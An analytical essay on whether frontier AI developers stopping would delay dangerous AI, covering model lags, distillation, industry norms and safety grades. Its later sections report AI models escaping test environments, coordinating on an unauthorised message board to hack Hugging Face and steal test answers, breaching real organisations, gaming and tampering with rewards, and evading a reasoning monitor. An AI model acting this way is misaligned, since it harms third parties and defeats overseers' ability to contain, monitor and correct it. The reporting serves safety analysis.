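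Anthropic's refusal did influence some people. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting its limits, and the head of OpenAI's robotics hardware team resigned over the contract that replaced Anthropic's. The criticism seems to have improved that contract. So a company that is pushed out can make its successor a little more careful, at least when the successor's own staff share the norm.

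### What developers did after the 2023 letter

No leading developer observed the six-month pause that the open letter of March 2023 requested, so nobody had to be replaced.

In May, less than two months later, Google told its developer conference that it was training Gemini, which it meant to compete with the best models. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released the weights of Llama 2. OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked, since Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4. The company gave no sign it had changed its plans because of the letter.

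Elon Musk, the pause letter's most famous signatory, had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, nearly two weeks before the letter appeared. The company was aiming for the frontier, and it released its first model, Grok, in November. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, also signed, and his company released new language models in April, though they were much too small for the pause to cover.

Signing the letter required no sacrifice and committed nobody to anything, so it is a weak test of what a real stigma would do. It does show that public support for a norm is a poor guide to who will obey it. One of the most publicly worried people in the industry was starting a company, which is a reason to doubt that the worried developers would leave and the unworried ones would stay.

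### Why some activities shrank and others did not

| Case | Who withdrew | Who carried on | Was the successor less careful? | Did the activity shrink? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven | Google, which later dropped its ban on weapons work | Palantir and others | It had fewer objections to the purpose; its technical care is hard to compare | No, it grew a great deal |
| Police facial recognition | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | Clearview AI and older suppliers | Clearview was less careful about privacy, but accurate | Only in some places with bans |
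| Solar geoengineering | Harvard | Make Sunsets, Stardust and a British agency | Make Sunsets was; the others vary | Not for long |
| Gene-edited babies | Almost the whole field | Nobody publicly for about seven years, then start-ups | The start-ups say they will do safety research first | Yes |
| Military use of Claude | Anthropic, involuntarily | OpenAI and xAI | They accepted looser terms of use | No |

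Gene editing is the only case in which the activity clearly stopped for years. The obvious difference is the law, since China imprisoned the man responsible and the United States had closed the route to approval. But scientists in many countries with different rules also held back, so the law doesn't explain everything. They would have risked their funding, jobs and chance to publish if they had gone ahead. Anyone who wanted to follow him also needed the cooperation of people who almost all shared the norm.

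Before 2025, gene-edited babies also had no buyer comparable in size to the Pentagon or a police department. A norm among suppliers can do little to stop a buyer who doesn't share it. The Pentagon wanted Maven and a model for its classified networks, and police departments wanted to identify suspects. When one supplier refused, each had the money and authority to find another.

The companies that left also gave up very little. Maven was a tiny part of Google's revenue, and police facial recognition was a minor product for Amazon and Microsoft. Frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so these two are less likely to comply with a general norm than Google, Amazon and Microsoft were with narrower ones. Anthropic did accept a large loss to keep two limits on how customers used its models, but it went on building the models.

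Like Maven, and more than gene editing, frontier AI has rich customers, including governments. Like gene editing, it needs a small number of highly trained people, who care what their colleagues think of them. It is more expensive than both. Make Sunsets could begin with balloons, and Clearview with a few engineers and a program for copying photographs, whereas training a frontier model costs enormous sums, so a newcomer could not easily replace a company that left. But in several of these cases the successor was already working in the field when the careful organisation left, and several companies that could take over are already working at the frontier.

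He Jiankui's experiment also shows why a norm that worked well for gene editing might not be good enough for superintelligence. When one man broke it and three children were born with edited genes, the world still had time to react. If the first recklessly built superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, nobody would have a chance to punish its builder or tighten the rules afterwards.

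## Whether the remaining developers could hold the frontier

If the careful companies stopped, the pace of AI would depend on how far behind the next developers are and how fast they would move with nobody ahead of them. Several groups have measured the gap, but nobody has measured the speed, which probably matters more.

### How far behind the others are

The simplest way to work out a lag in months is to look backwards. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model that scores no higher had its weights released. He uses the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Measured this way, a lag grows by a day every day and drops when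 the follower releases a better model. By 3 December, it had grown to 93 days.

A second method uses many benchmarks at once. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The method only measures how long past gaps lasted, so it can't show when anyone will match today's best model.

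Mozilla uses data from METR, a group that tests AI models, to compare the length of tasks that open and closed models can handle. Open models are about 4.4 months behind on this measure. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag implies that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports results from a similar Epoch index for cybersecurity.

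| Who trails | Lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, by length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open-weight models, on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Open-weight models, on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
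| Open-weight models, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The followers' lag in the table nearly doubles on private benchmarks, which suggests that they are less capable than their public scores imply. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but can't easily train on private ones. Part of the difference may come from how the tests are run. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and some of those hosts may run the models in ways that slightly lower their scores.

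*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives an example of a misleading launch. Moonshot released Kimi K3 seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with benchmark results that seemed to put it level with the American frontier. The essay's answer is "Not quite", and Raschka puts K3 95 days behind when its weights came out. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That range seems more useful than the shortest figures for judging who could build something dangerous.

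The measurements also differ on whether open models are catching up. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If that rate and the rate for closed models both held, open models would draw level in less than a year. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

The American leaders are much closer to each other. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174, in late November. A few days later, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) estimated that Anthropic would end up with less than a month of lead to use for alignment. CA23 infers this from the current situation, and believes Anthropic is following something like Plan C, racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then pausing. The equal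 scores fit that estimate. If Anthropic alone stopped and OpenAI kept its current pace, the frontier would hardly be affected.

### Why today's lag is not the delay

Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous capability in 12 months, and a follower moving at the same pace would reach it in 15. If the leader stops and the follower keeps its pace, the leader's exit delays the danger by three months. But if the follower slows to half its speed, it needs 30 months, and the delay is 18 months.

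If the leader is M months from the capability, the follower is L months behind, and the follower then moves at r times its old speed, the delay is (M + L)/r − M months. The table uses 12 months for M and invented values for L and r.

| Follower's speed after the exit | 1 month behind | 3 months behind | 9 months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter faster | 2 months sooner | No change | 5 months later |
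| Unchanged | 1 month later | 3 months later | 9 months later |
| A quarter slower | 5 months later | 8 months later | 16 months later |
| Half as fast | 14 months later | 18 months later | 30 months later |

If the leading developers stopped, the length of the delay would depend more on how much speed the remaining developers kept than on how far behind they were. A follower one month behind that loses half its speed can cause a longer delay than one nine months behind that keeps its speed. The lag alone therefore doesn't show whether stopping is futile or worthwhile.

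tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this point about China. They want to know what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down, and they divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. Homegrown capabilities come from China's own chips, talent and data. US-derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, training on the outputs of American models, bought training environments, espionage, researchers returning from America, and help from American models in ordinary work.

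Even the second part wouldn't disappear entirely if the leaders stopped. Nvidia would still make chips that smugglers could sell, and returning researchers would remember what they had learned. Followers would mainly lose new models to copy and new discoveries to learn from.

### What followers get from leaders

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch.

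In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American government agencies later accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. The companies making the accusations have a commercial interest in them, but Reuters found other evidence. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

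There is disagreement over what to call these campaigns. Anthropic calls them attacks, and the American policy institute SCSP titled its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Buterin says he has "a hard time taking seriously" the label "distillation attackers", which he considers a pejorative. His objection has some merit, since prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Still, creating thousands of false accounts is different from downloading a model whose owner has given it away. The choice of label doesn't affect how fast followers would move alone, because a company that depends on a rival's outputs does so whether or not it stole them.

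How much Chinese labs depend on American models is uncertain. *America First*, an essay written after Kimi K3's release, concludes that the model "is definitely borrowing something" from American ones, but that this doesn't explain all of its abilities. The essay credits Chinese labs with several techniques that American labs have since made central to their own designs. It also says that slowing American companies would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere. Analysts told Osmonbekov that distillation wasn't the only explanation for China's progress, and Osmonbekov's article attributes much of that progress to efficiency.

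Distillation also helps developers most when they are far behind, because a model learns less from a better model's answers once it is nearly as good. If Anthropic stopped training new models but kept selling Claude, its rivals could keep distilling Claude for months and would slow down only as they caught up. If Anthropic shut down entirely, they would lose access to Claude immediately.

Leaders also help other developers by showing that something works. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek still matched o1 on several benchmarks within 4.3 months, using a method it worked out largely for itself and then published. Knowing that such a model was possible presumably spared DeepSeek some of the spending on failed approaches that a developer at the frontier has to bear.

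Staff also carry knowledge between companies. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. Published methods probably matter less to this argument, because the leading American companies now publish few details of their training. DeepSeek and other open-weight developers publish a lot, and would continue to do so if the careful companies left.

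### Where the chips, staff and money would go

A company that leaves the frontier frees resources that might speed up its rivals. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. If even a small part of that computing power came onto the market, a rival could use it to train larger models or run more experiments.

Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. In March 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned data-centre projects in the United States and Europe, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. Both rivals wanted it because they were short of computing power.

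Staff could move faster still. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the company's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to accept. They stayed only because Altman returned. Those employees wanted to keep building frontier AI, though. Researchers at a company that had stopped out of conviction might be less willing to join a rival, and much would depend on whether they had shared in the decision.

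The evidence is mixed on whether the remaining developers would gain funding. Customers who left Anthropic would take a share of its revenue to other companies, and Parekh puts that revenue at $81 billion a year. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that whether open models keep up depends more on economics than on ability, and that only real revenue brings further investment. Investors, however, may not move their money to the remaining developers as customers would. Martin reports that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown in September. If investors had expected money only to move from cautious companies to bolder ones, they would have had less reason to sell the whole sector. One week of share prices is not conclusive, but it suggests that a prominent exit might lead investors to take money out of AI as well as move it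 between companies.

The amount of resources a company frees also depends on what it stops doing. A company that closed completely would free nearly all of them, but one that ended its training runs and kept selling its existing models would keep its revenue and need many of its chips to serve customers.

Most of these resources would go to other American companies. US export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to the most advanced chips, so a data centre that Anthropic gave up in Texas would be far more useful to OpenAI than to Moonshot. American rivals could plausibly end up in the top row of the earlier table, moving faster than before. Chinese developers would lose models to copy and gain few chips, so they are more likely to end up near the bottom of the table.

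### Whether a norm can reach developers who don't share it

A developer that doesn't care about disapproval still needs suppliers, money and staff, and the people who provide them might care.

The obvious way to apply pressure is through chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If these three refused to supply frontier training, hardly anybody outside China could continue. But much of Nvidia's revenue comes from frontier AI, and even the law has trouble controlling where chips go, so a norm without legal force would presumably have more. According to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic complained in May 2026 that Chinese labs get round export controls by smuggling chips and using data centres abroad.

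Cloud providers have sometimes withdrawn services from a customer in response to disapproval. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit, after employees had protested and the Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. A frontier AI developer that lost one provider could easily move to another in the same way. The largest cloud providers develop frontier AI themselves or invest in companies that do, so they would have to condemn their own business before refusing to serve other developers.

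Investors face a similar conflict. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027. At that level of spending, many people would lose money if frontier work became unacceptable.

Customers seem the least likely of all to enforce a norm. American developers build on Chinese models even though American officials have accused the companies behind them of copying, and Mozilla lists the best open model at 60% of the price of the leading closed model. People who won't pay more to avoid a model with a bad reputation are unlikely to do so for the sake of a norm.

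Employees have the most influence where their skills are scarce and their friends and colleagues share the norm. Both conditions hold in San Francisco. A laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou hires largely from people whose colleagues may never have heard the argument for the norm, or may have heard it only as an American complaint about China.

### Less careful American companies

Other American companies could hold the frontier. OpenAI is already there, and Google and xAI are usually within a few months of the leaders. The frontier would move back by much only if all three stopped too. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, would then be about six months behind where they left off.

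These companies are also the ones a norm could most easily influence. They hire from the same pool of researchers and depend on the same American investors. Martin notes that Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, which is at least a sign that OpenAI's leaders respond to the mood around them. So the companies most likely to reach the frontier are also the most likely to comply with a norm.

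How carefully the remaining developers would build is harder to predict from their position. OpenAI might slow down if Anthropic were no longer close behind, or it might gain Anthropic's customers and chips and speed up.

### Chinese developers

No Chinese company has yet led the field, and American companies have developed every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but argued that America's much larger stock of advanced chips would matter more. On Epoch's figures, the gap between Chinese and American models never fell below four months.

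The shortage of chips is severe. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, and OpenAI spent even more. Efficiency can make up for part of the difference, as DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of OpenAI's training compute. Followers can make up the difference most easily because they can concentrate their few chips on approaches that have already worked for others.

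America could widen its lead over China without any developer stopping. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) finds that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. In May, Anthropic thought America and its allies could hold a longer lead, of 12 to 24 months, by 2028 if governments closed the loopholes quickly. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and looks relatively fixable. If they are right, careful American companies could slow down at less risk by first making their models harder to copy.

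TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would "serve no one's interests". President Trump also refused to slow down, because he thought China would catch up.

That reply is poor evidence that China would reject every form of restraint. Amodei had written in his essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and had proposed keeping the export controls that hold Chinese companies back. A government could reject that package and still accept limits that applied equally to both countries. But the reply shows that a norm is less persuasive abroad when its promoters also present it as a way to stay ahead.

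Since August 2023, Chinese government measures have covered companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials designed these measures mainly to control the content models produce, and the measures barely address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. China's national AI safety framework lists loss of human control among the risks, but it is non-binding guidance.

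Some Chinese companies have promised more. Zhipu signed the international commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, whose signatories promise not to build or release a model if they can't keep its most severe risks below thresholds they have set. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments on testing for dangers and protecting data. These promises are voluntary, like the one Anthropic withdrew, so they are weak evidence of how the companies would behave if they took the lead.

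If Chinese developers did stop, they would more likely be obeying a government order than a norm. The Chinese government already decides which AI services companies may offer to the public, and it could halt a training run without waiting for disapproval of frontier AI to spread.

### Rogue groups

A terrorist or criminal group could not take over the frontier by training its own models. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and the leading companies have since committed sums thousands of times larger to computing power. A group would also have to obtain scarce chips, large amounts of electricity and a team of specialists without attracting attention.

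DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model does not show that a developer could hold the frontier cheaply. The figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and the price of buying the chips. It is also what a skilled company spent to come close to a frontier that others had already reached.

Rogue groups therefore depend on models that other developers release or fail to protect. By Barry's measure, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, so rogue groups will probably keep getting new models from open releases.

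If the careful companies stopped, and open-weight developers slowed down because they had less to copy, rogue groups would wait longer for each improvement. But defenders would also have a smaller lead over those groups. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Companies that protect computer networks can now use closed models about half a year before attackers can download anything as good. If closed models stopped improving, each new open release would shorten that head start.

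## Whether careful developers are safer and make others safer

If the careful developers left the frontier, the world would lose any extra safety they build into their own models and any safety improvements they bring about at other companies. Either loss could be large or close to nothing, and most of the evidence is indirect.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best from A (4 points) to F (0 points), and the institute averaged their grades.

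| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Zhipu (listed as Z.ai) | 0.88 | D- | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |
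| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

"Current harms" mainly covers how models perform on safety tests and how robust their safeguards are. It also covers known incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The other three areas are risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The index doesn't grade Moonshot.

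The worry about reckless developers depends on the gap between the company that leaves and the one that takes over. If Anthropic left and OpenAI took its place, the leader's score would fall a little, from 2.66 to 2.28. If the top three all left, it would fall much further, to 1.32 at best and to 0.65 if xAI took over.

A company's home country is a poor guide to its score. One American, one Chinese and one European company failed, and xAI, which is American, scored below two Chinese companies, Zhipu and Alibaba.

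### What the grades can't show

The experts mostly graded companies on their documents. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves, so it assumes that official reports are true. It can't see how much they invest in protecting their model weights, and it concedes that it may undervalue safety culture. A company could write an excellent policy, ignore it and still score well for some time.

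A few indicators also reflect the institute's own projects, such as whether a company answered its survey (five of the nine did) or endorsed its 2025 statement on superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the graders were already very worried about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That may be true of some indicators, but a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral hasn't published one.

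Zhipu and Alibaba do better on current harms, the area closest to actual outcomes. Both got a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. Their overall scores are low largely because they publish little about how they assess risks and govern themselves. They may be less careful than the American leaders, but the index is better evidence that they are less open.

The best grade in existential safety, the area that matters most if the danger comes from superintelligence, is a D+. The graders found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". The gap between the best and worst grades is smaller than in any other area, although the six companies that got an F, the lowest possible grade, may differ in ways the grades don't show.

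Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It didn't think they could have made one that would be very hard to stop.

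METR's report documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it let any of them withdraw without the public knowing. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to its findings. METR is the group best placed to rank the companies, but it has a reason not to because it needs their cooperation.

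However, METR has criticised Anthropic, the top-ranked company. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026), which had also seen some private material, said in its original review that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. A company that published no such argument would have avoided this criticism. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the August one revealed alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

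### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan's *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (2026) dates the start of the escape to around 9 July. The models also exploited a security gap in code run by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Modal says the models didn't breach its own platform.

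OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own tests until the weekend of 18 July. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack on a message board that they weren't supposed to have.

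OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. One model took data from a real company even after recognising that the company was real. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers. The third stopped when it realised that its target was real.

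Anthropic first said these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their task. It also found a fourth incident, from January.

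| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the models got out | They broke out of a sealed environment | They used a connection left open by mistake |
| How they worked | Many agents coordinated | Each agent worked alone |
| How long the company took to notice | About a week | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents, and seven for the fourth |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face detected the attack | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure led it to look |

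The OpenAI incident was more alarming because the agents defeated the barrier and worked together. Anthropic says its models behaved less badly, though METR has since begun an independent investigation. But Anthropic took much longer to notice, and might have taken even longer if OpenAI had kept quiet.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treats both cases as raising the same question of how well AI companies secure the places where they test their models. Amodei largely agrees. He thinks every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to them, rather than dismiss it as one company's failure.

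The incidents therefore show a shared weakness in containing and monitoring models, and perhaps a smaller difference in how badly the models behaved. We can't tell from them whether the other developers are better or worse. A company that never searches its records finds no incidents to disclose, so counting known incidents makes the companies that search most thoroughly seem the most dangerous.

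Models from a single company can also differ a great deal, so a company's reputation is only a rough guide to what its next model will do. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time.

### What care costs and what it buys

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several sacrifices of time or revenue, all from before the July disclosures:

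- In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, because the model had started to game its rewards.
- In April it froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the tasks on which models practise and earn rewards. It found problems in more than 10% of those in use.
- It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

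These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race, but the same account shows how competition can leave too little time for care. Anthropic froze the environments after its staff had produced them faster than its systems could check them. Some human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed warnings from the automated checks, and the security work missed the tests that outside partners ran, where the break-ins happened.

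Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training after the break-ins, but there is no equally detailed account of what the other companies gave up. The index found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, so xAI seems unlikely to have made similar sacrifices.

To find out what the checks were achieving, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed cheating. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own rewards, and gave advice on making biological weapons when it expected a grader to reward it for doing so. The version from before this training behaved better, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

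This is fairly good evidence that care in training changes how a model behaves. It probably overstates the difference between companies, because Anthropic compared its normal training with training designed to go wrong. No rival sets out to train its models on tasks that reward cheating, although a hurried one might include many such tasks by mistake.

### Which safety practices have spread

A careful company might also make its rivals safer by setting an example, as Amodei predicts in his idea of a "race to the top". If so, we would expect other companies to adopt safety practices after the careful company does, even when no law or scandal explains the change equally well.

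Published safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice spreading.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic published its first RSP |
| October 2023 | Leading companies published safety policies at the British government's request, before its summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025 |
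| February 2025 | Meta published a framework, and xAI published a draft |
| January 2026 | A California law began requiring large frontier developers to publish one |

Anthropic published first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the same basic design of matching safeguards to capabilities. Anthropic's example probably explains much of what they wrote. Governments seem to have had more influence on when companies published. Google DeepMind published just before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI just before the deadline set there. Five companies have since published fuller versions, which the index links to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

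Anthropic's example and the law are partly linked causes. Anthropic supported the California bill before it passed, and legislators can more easily require something that a leading company already does. But a promise without legal force wasn't enough for every company. Zhipu and Mistral both signed one in Seoul, and the index found no published framework from either.

The use of embedded evaluators spread faster, but several events may have contributed. In early 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff arranged for METR to look for weaknesses from inside the company. OpenAI let investigators work on its premises in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September Amodei promised ongoing access, and Altman matched the promise within days.

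Altman did so before the White House accord recommended similar steps, so Anthropic's example is a likely cause. But Altman and Amodei were also under unusual public pressure after the break-ins and Coxon's resignation. Without it, Altman might have ignored the offer, or Amodei might never have made it. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The practice will have spread properly only when evaluators at both companies have enough access to find problems that would embarrass the companies.

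Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, and the new model is still far better at hacking.

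A closed developer can filter out dangerous requests to its model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such filters. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is harder to undo. In August 2025, OpenAI filtered some material on chemical and biological weapons out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, so Moonshot had a rival's example to follow.

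Moonshot also had other reasons to look responsible. Washington had debated a ban on open weights that summer, and American companies were among the users of Chinese models. No public evidence shows which of these reasons mattered most. Amodei's story about recruits seems the least likely explanation, since few people choose between a job at Moonshot and one at Anthropic. Still, Moonshot accepted a visible loss of performance for safety, which a purely reckless developer would have no reason to do.

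### Weaker promises and faster products

Competition has also spread less helpful practices. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One grader wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The dates don't fit that accusation very well, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both tied their safeguards to their rivals' behaviour at least ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. Anthropic may have been following its rivals as much as leading them, although its own exception for reckless competitors came even earlier. Either way, the leading companies failed to keep the practice that would have required the most sacrifice.

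Companies have also hurried releases to keep up with each other. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that an employee had called Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI unveiled the model a day before Google's annual developer conference. It said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. More recently, the index found that OpenAI had finished outside testing only after a period of broad internal use.

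These cases show that a company's testing depends partly on its rivals' release dates. None of them shows a careful company causing the hurry, but Anthropic's releases now presumably put the same pressure on others.

Rivals copy a careful company's products as well as its safety practices. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, in February 2025. OpenAI followed with Codex CLI two months later, and Google with Gemini CLI four months later. They had taken three and eight months to follow Anthropic's safety framework. Other companies were already selling coding assistants, so somebody would soon have built such agents anyway. But Amodei wants to slow the field down partly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors, which he said was happening at Anthropic too.

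### How much careful building can achieve

Amodei argues for staying at the frontier on the grounds that AI's risk depends heavily on how people build it. He rejects the idea that developing it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether criminals can misuse a model depends on its safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

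Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He agrees that developers' mistakes can make the risks much worse, and he thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks even the best company's practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. If he is right, a company that races in order to set a good example makes its rivals race faster and gives them an inadequate standard to copy.

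He also has a small doubt about the story of the recruits, because someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever they think Anthropic is proud of. Its rivals may therefore get a false idea of what candidates care about. He still expects the effect to be good in most cases.

Anthropic's experiment with flawed training supports Amodei as far as current models go. The break-ins give more support to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't show that its models might behave so badly. When it later tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the worst incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. Other monitors caught the incident.

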